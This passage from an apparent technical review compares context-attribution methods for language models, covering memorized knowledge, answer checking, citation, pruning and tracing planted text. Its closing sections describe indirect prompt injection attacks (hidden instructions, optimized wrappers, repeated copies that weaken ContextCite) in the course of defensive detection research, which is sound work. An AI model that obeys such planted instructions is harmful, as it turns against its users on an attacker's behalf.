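Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, studied this by controlling part of what the model knew. They further trained three models, Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, on a collection of cybersecurity texts. For each of 1,987 multiple-choice questions, they built a context from six passages, three from those texts and three from a collection they had kept out of the training. The extra training raised Llama-3-8B's accuracy without context from 42.2 to 76.6 percent and Qwen3-8B's from 53.8 to 96.8 percent, so the models had clearly learned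 the material.

They tested four attribution methods: ContextCite, AttriBoT, TracLLM (a search method for long contexts) and TokenShapley, which compares the model's internal representations instead of deleting text. One test measured how closely each method's rankings of the passages before and after the extra training agreed, on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives most weight to the top places. ContextCite scored 0.42 on Llama-3-8B, 0.39 on Qwen3-8B and 0.56 on Qwen3-32B. The other methods did no better overall, with scores between 0.34 and 0.47. Two random orderings of six passages would score about 0.3, so the agreement is weak.

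By ContextCite's definition, a passage's score should fall once the model has learned its content, because the model needs the passage less and deleting it should matter less. After the training, the scores did fall for the three methods that measure changes in probability, while TokenShapley's barely moved. Trinh and colleagues treat such a change as a fault, since a passage that helps to answer the question still helps after the model has learned its content.

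In a second test, the researchers checked whether the scores show which passages the model had already learned. The best method was correct 52 percent of the time, barely better than the 50 percent expected from guessing. To label passages with ContextCite, the researchers divided each passage's score by the highest score in the context. For a model that could answer perfectly without context, they labeled a passage as new information if it had at least half the top score, and otherwise as already known.

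This rule gives the same label to a passage that repeats what the model learned in training and to one that is irrelevant. The test also used only questions that the model could answer correctly without context, so deleting context had little effect. This version of ContextCite also predicted log-probabilities instead of logits. If a deletion lowers a probability from 0.999 to 0.99, the logit falls by 2.3 but the log-probability by only 0.009, so the original version might have detected small effects that this one missed. Even so, it is hard to avoid the main conclusion that a low score has at least two possible causes and that the score alone isn't enough to distinguish them.

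Abbas and colleagues got a similar result in their test of altered facts. They ran ContextCite on Qwen2.5-7B with 64 ablations per claim and checked whether its scores could distinguish between claims made from memory and claims that followed the passages. It scored 0.507, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. They explain that deleting a passage measures how much it adds to a claim's probability, not where the claim came from.

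Trinh and colleagues also question the measures on which ContextCite scores well. On HotpotQA, TyDi QA and CNN DailyMail, ContextCite had the highest LDS of the four methods for every model, between 0.77 and 0.97. They argue that the LDS favours ContextCite by construction, because ContextCite fits its weights to random ablations and the LDS then tests how well it predicts the effects of random ablations.

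This is a fair objection to using the LDS to rank methods. Leave-one-out is meant to estimate the effect of removing one source from an otherwise full context, but the LDS tests whether it predicts something else. The top-1 drop, in turn, favours leave-one-out because it measures that effect directly. On Qwen3-8B, removing AttriBoT's top-ranked sources caused much larger drops than removing ContextCite's on all three datasets, and AttriBoT still led at k = 5. The LDS is not circular, though, because it uses ablations held out from the fit, and ContextCite can score badly on it, as the single-word test and the example with five copies show. A high LDS is good evidence that the scores predict the effects of deletions, but it is no evidence about where the model's knowledge came from.

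The remaining disagreement is about what a score should mean. Trinh and colleagues want a passage that supports a correct answer to score high even if the model learned the fact in training. Their example is documentation stating that a certain command works in an older version of a programming library. If the model already learned this in training, the passage scores low, and a system that discards low-scoring passages would throw away the evidence a user needs to check the answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues accept that the low score may be unintuitive but consider it correct, because the model did not rely on the passage.

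The first view is right about what a user looking for evidence needs, but providing it is the job of corroborative attribution. The second view is slightly too strong in equating a low score with a lack of reliance. In the test by Abbas and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original fact without any context for 220 of the claims, yet it followed the altered passage in 191 of those cases. A low score therefore shows that the statement would have been about as likely without the source, but not whether the model used the source when it was there.

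When every source scores low, one extra pass with the whole context removed narrows down the cause. If the statement stays likely, the model could have produced it from memory or from the earlier part of its response. If the statement becomes unlikely, repetition is a likely cause. Abbas and colleagues tested how well removing the whole context distinguishes memory from context. It scored 0.62 to 0.75 across six models, better than ContextCite's 0.507 on the same scale, but it still misclassifies many claims.

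## Does ContextCite help to verify answers, prune contexts and find planted text?

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tried using the scores to help a model check its own answers, to shorten a context before the model answers again, and to find text that an attacker has planted. All three uses depend only on which sources rank highest, so they can work even when the scores are inaccurate estimates of how much deleting a source would lower the probability.

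### Checking an answer

An answer is less likely to be right if the sources that led to it don't support it. To test this idea, Cohen-Wang and colleagues had Llama-3-8B answer 1,000 questions each from HotpotQA and Natural Questions, and then took these steps:

1. Run ContextCite on the answer with 256 ablations and keep the k highest-scoring sentences. For HotpotQA, keep every document that contains one of them.
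2. Have the model merge the question and its answer into a single statement.
3. Give the model only the kept text and ask whether one can conclude that the statement is true.
4. Use the probability of "yes" as the score of the answer.

For comparison, they also asked the model to judge each answer from the whole context. They measured success by the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

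On HotpotQA, the gain over using the whole context was largest at k = 1, where it was 5.0 percent, and fell to 1.2 percent at k = 16. On Natural Questions, the gain peaked at 4.8 percent with eight sentences, and using 128 sentences did slightly worse than using the whole context. These figures are probably percentage points, though the paper doesn't specify. If they are relative changes, the best gains are closer to 3 percentage points.

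Cohen-Wang and colleagues write that the sources can "greatly improve" a model's ability to verify its statements. That seems too strong, because the AUCs they plot reach only about 0.66 on HotpotQA and 0.74 on Natural Questions. Even at the best setting, a wrong answer would outscore a right one about a third of the time on the first dataset and a quarter on the second.

It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from attribution, because the experiment compared the top sources only with the full text. Sentences chosen by a simple search might have helped as much. The result at k = 1 is also a little strange, because one document should rarely be enough to prove an answer to HotpotQA's multi-document questions. The model may have been checking something simpler, such as whether the answer fits the document.

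Verification is also difficult when a model answers correctly from memory, because the sources can all score near zero. The top k sources may then be irrelevant, leaving the checking model no grounds to say "yes". Finally, the experiment used a model as the checker, so it doesn't show that people verify answers faster or better with ContextCite.

### Training a model to cite

Chuang and colleagues provide better evidence that the sources ContextCite finds usually support the statement. They used LongBench-Cite, a benchmark of five datasets with long documents. GPT-4o judges whether the cited sentences support each statement and whether each citation is relevant, and the two judgments are combined into a citation F1 out of 100. To get citations from ContextCite, they kept sentences with a score of at least 1.5, merged neighbouring ones, and cited at most four of the resulting passages.

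| Method | Model | Citation F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting the model to cite | Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7 |
| ContextCite, 32 ablations | Llama-3.1-8B | 64.3 |
| ContextCite, 256 ablations | Llama-3.1-8B | 68.9 |
| Training on example citations | LongCite-8B | 73.8 |
| SelfCite, choosing among candidates | LongCite-8B | 77.5 |
| SelfCite, training | LongCite-8B | 77.9 |
| SelfCite, both | LongCite-8B | 79.1 |
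| Anthropic's citation service | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 81.3 |

A small model that was poor at writing its own citations did far better when ContextCite supplied them. With 32 ablations, its score came close to the 65.6 that GPT-4o got when prompted to cite.

SelfCite starts from LongCite-8B, a version of Llama-3.1-8B that another group trained to write sentence numbers after each statement. For every statement, the model proposes ten lists of citations, and SelfCite picks the one with the highest sum of necessity and sufficiency. Chuang and colleagues then trained the model on answers to 2,000 questions to prefer the chosen lists to its original ones. The trained model can cite well without any ablations.

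In training, the chosen lists were slightly longer than the rejected originals, so the model learned to cite more sentences rather than choose better ones. Its F1 on HotpotQA fell from 64.1 to 60.5. When the researchers padded the rejected lists with random nearby sentences, F1 rose to 71.5.

SelfCite beats ContextCite partly because it only has to choose among citations from a model already trained to write them. The benchmark also measures whether the cited sentences support the statement. If the model misread a sentence and based its statement on it, the benchmark would count that sentence as a bad citation, even though ContextCite should return it.

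ContextCite can also replace the example citations in training. Chuang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 11,000 responses labelled by ContextCite, which gave an F1 of 65.7. The SelfCite steps then raised it to 71.5. But the first round of training lowered the correctness of the model's answers from 71.7 to 64.6. They suspect this was because they left out ordinary instruction data.

### Pruning the context

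Models sometimes misuse a relevant sentence because a long context surrounds it with distractions. Pruning is meant to fix this. The model answers once from the full context, then answers the question again from only the top k sources for its first answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this with Llama-3-8B on 1,000 examples from each of the same two datasets. They scored each answer by F1, which here measures its word overlap with the reference answer.

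| HotpotQA, k | Change in F1 | Natural Questions, k | Change in F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.3% | 4 | −0.4% |
| 2 | +2.7% | 8 | +0.6% |
| 4 | +3.1% | 16 | +1.2% |
| 8 | +1.3% | 32 | +1.3% |
| 16 | 0.0% | 64 | +0.6% |
| | | 128 | −0.1% |

When k is too small, pruning removes text that the answer needs, and when k is large, most of the distractions stay in. The best k is 4 for one dataset and 32 for the other. A user has to choose k before knowing the right answers, so the typical gain is probably below the peak.

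Pruning keeps the sources behind an answer that may be wrong. Cohen-Wang and colleagues explain why it can still help by distinguishing two kinds of error. Suppose a user asks when a bridge opened, and the context describes two bridges with similar names. If the model found the right paragraph but mixed in a date from elsewhere, removing the rest of the text may correct the answer. But if the model relied on the paragraph about the wrong bridge, that paragraph will score highest. Pruning will then keep it and may delete the right one, in which case the model can't correct its answer.

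The modest gains suggest that distraction does cause some errors, at least in this 8-billion-parameter model from 2024. The experiment didn't test stronger models, which may be harder to distract. It also didn't compare ContextCite with an ordinary search that ranks sentences by their relevance to the question. Such a search would take much less compute than 256 ablations, and its results wouldn't depend on which sources the model used for its first answer.

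Pruning is riskier when most of the context is useful. Trinh and colleagues chose six cybersecurity passages for their relevance to the question, then measured how much of the context's benefit remained when they kept only the top few. For Llama-3-8B before its extra training, keeping only ContextCite's top passage preserved 38 percent of the accuracy that the full context added, and keeping the top three preserved 63 percent.

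### Finding a subset that reproduces the answer

ContextCite doesn't check whether its top sources are enough to produce the same answer. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran, 2026) presents BLIP, a system that searches for a small part of the text that is enough for the model to give the same answer as it does from the full text, or an equivalent one. Trying every subset would take far too many model calls, so BLIP combines several search strategies, each guaranteed to end with a minimal subset that passes this check.

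Their example comes from a project with journalists, who extract the names of police officers from more than 3,500 use-of-force records. A record can be up to 35 pages long, and the journalists often check the answers by hand. Checking a short passage that yields the same name would save them much of this reading.

Simpler methods often fail to find such a passage. When Lin and colleagues asked models to list the lines behind their answers, those lines reproduced the answer in 65 percent of cases for GPT-4o-mini and 74 percent for GPT-4o. Retrieving the most relevant tenth of the text worked in 49 to 78 percent of cases, depending on the dataset. BLIP's subsets always reproduce the answer, and finding them costs about as much as the original query.

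BLIP is useful for checking an answer but can't improve one the way pruning can, because its subset reproduces wrong answers as faithfully as right ones. Reproducing the answer also doesn't prove that the model used the passage, since the model might know the answer from training. BLIP can return several distinct subsets for a user who wants more evidence.

### Finding planted text

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document so that a model reading it will follow them. If the instructions changed the response, their sentence should get a high score. Cohen-Wang and colleagues therefore suggest scoring the sources of a suspicious response and having a person inspect the top few. They tested this on three sets of attacks:

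| Model | Planted text | Cases | Ranked first | In the top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | handwritten instructions | 20 | 90% | 100% |
| Phi-3-mini | characters optimized for each article | 22 | 85% | 85% |
| Llama-3-8B | instructions inside one optimized wrapper | 91 | 99% | 100% |

The handwritten instructions were single sentences in Wikipedia articles, meant, for example, to make the model refuse a question, state something false or answer in another language. For the second set, a program adjusted a short string of characters in an article to make the model refuse to summarize it. This worked in only about 2 percent of 1,000 attempts. The third set used one string of gibberish, optimized in advance, that makes a model more likely to follow any instruction it surrounds. It worked in 91 of 100 cases, and ContextCite ranked the planted text first in 90 of them.

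According to the paper's main text, ContextCite ranks the planted text first more than 95 percent of the time for both handwritten and optimized attacks. But the appendix gives a rate of 90 percent for handwritten attacks, or 18 of 20. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68 to 99 percent. Pooling all 133 cases gives about 95 percent, but two-thirds of them use the same wrapper. The appendix table also swaps the citations for the two optimized attacks, though the model names make clear which is which.

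Some of the misses are reasonable. One planted instruction only made the model add a wrong detail to an otherwise normal answer about a pool player, so the genuine sentences accounted for most of the response. In another case, the model refused to summarize an article about a town, and ContextCite gave the highest score to a sentence about a protester who had set himself on fire. The model also refused without the planted text, so ContextCite had probably found the real cause.

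A more serious gap is that the experiment included no clean contexts, so it gives no false-alarm rate. Some source always ranks first, whether or not anyone has tampered with the text. If one context in 1,000 is poisoned, a person who checks the top-ranked sentence for every response will read about 1,000 sentences to find one attack. A fixed cut-off for the score wouldn't solve this, because legitimate sources can also have very high scores. The results support using ContextCite to investigate a response that already looks wrong, but not to decide which responses are suspicious.

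### Longer contexts and repeated instructions

Two later methods carry out the same kind of investigation in longer texts. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) splits the context into groups of passages, scores each group, discards the lower-scoring half and divides the rest again until single passages remain. *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) instead averages the model's attention on the five most-attended tokens of each passage, and repeats this on 30 random selections of the passages. It uses random selections because several planted passages with the same aim would otherwise split the model's attention between them.

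Both groups tested documents averaging about 10,000 to 18,000 words, split into 100-word passages. They planted five copies of an instruction to give a certain wrong answer in each document and had each method select five passages. Precision is the share of selected passages that contained planted text. All results are for Llama-3.1-8B, and the times are for MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several facts.

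| Method | Precision, MuSiQue | Precision, NarrativeQA (stories) | Precision, QMSum (meetings) | Seconds per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 192 |
| ContextCite, 500 ablations | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 411 |
| AT2 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 3 |
| Each passage alone | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 4 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 404 |
| AttnTrace | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 22 |

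The ContextCite figures are identical in the two papers, so they are one test. The test is also hard for ContextCite, because its weights shrink quickly when the context repeats something. The original experiments planted the text only once, so the lower precision here may be due more to repetition than to length. An attacker could exploit this weakness by repeating the planted instruction.

Another method avoids the problem by giving the model each passage alone and measuring the probability of the response. It performs nearly as well as TracLLM in about a hundredth of the time, but it misses most planted passages that work only in combination. In two tests with pairs of such passages on GPT-4o-mini, it found 14 and 36 percent of them, while TracLLM found 95 and 91 percent.

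ContextCite also trailed when the planted text was false statements instead of instructions. With five false passages among the 50 retrieved, its precision was 0.74 to 0.83 on three datasets, compared with 0.89 to 0.96 for AttnTrace. AT2, which had beaten ContextCite on planted instructions, did worse here, at 0.60 to 0.66.

Users of closed models can still trace planted text with an open model. In the AttnTrace experiments, Wang and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B to trace responses that GPT-5 had written from documents with three planted instructions. The five passages they identified included 92 percent of the planted text on average, and removing them cut the attack's success rate from 60 percent to zero.

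Like the original ContextCite tests, these comparisons start from a response already known to be bad. Wang and colleagues also tried running AttnTrace before a detector, a program that judges whether a text contains planted instructions. The detector DataSentinel, which was not trained on long texts, raised a false alarm on every clean document. When it read only the three passages that AttnTrace ranked highest, its false alarm rate fell to at most 6 percent, but it missed up to 21 percent of the successful attacks, depending on their type.

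ContextCite could supply the passages in the same way, but the experiment didn't test that combination. Even a 6 percent false-alarm rate would be a burden where attacks are rare. If one document in 1,000 were poisoned, there would be about 60 false alarms for each real attack.
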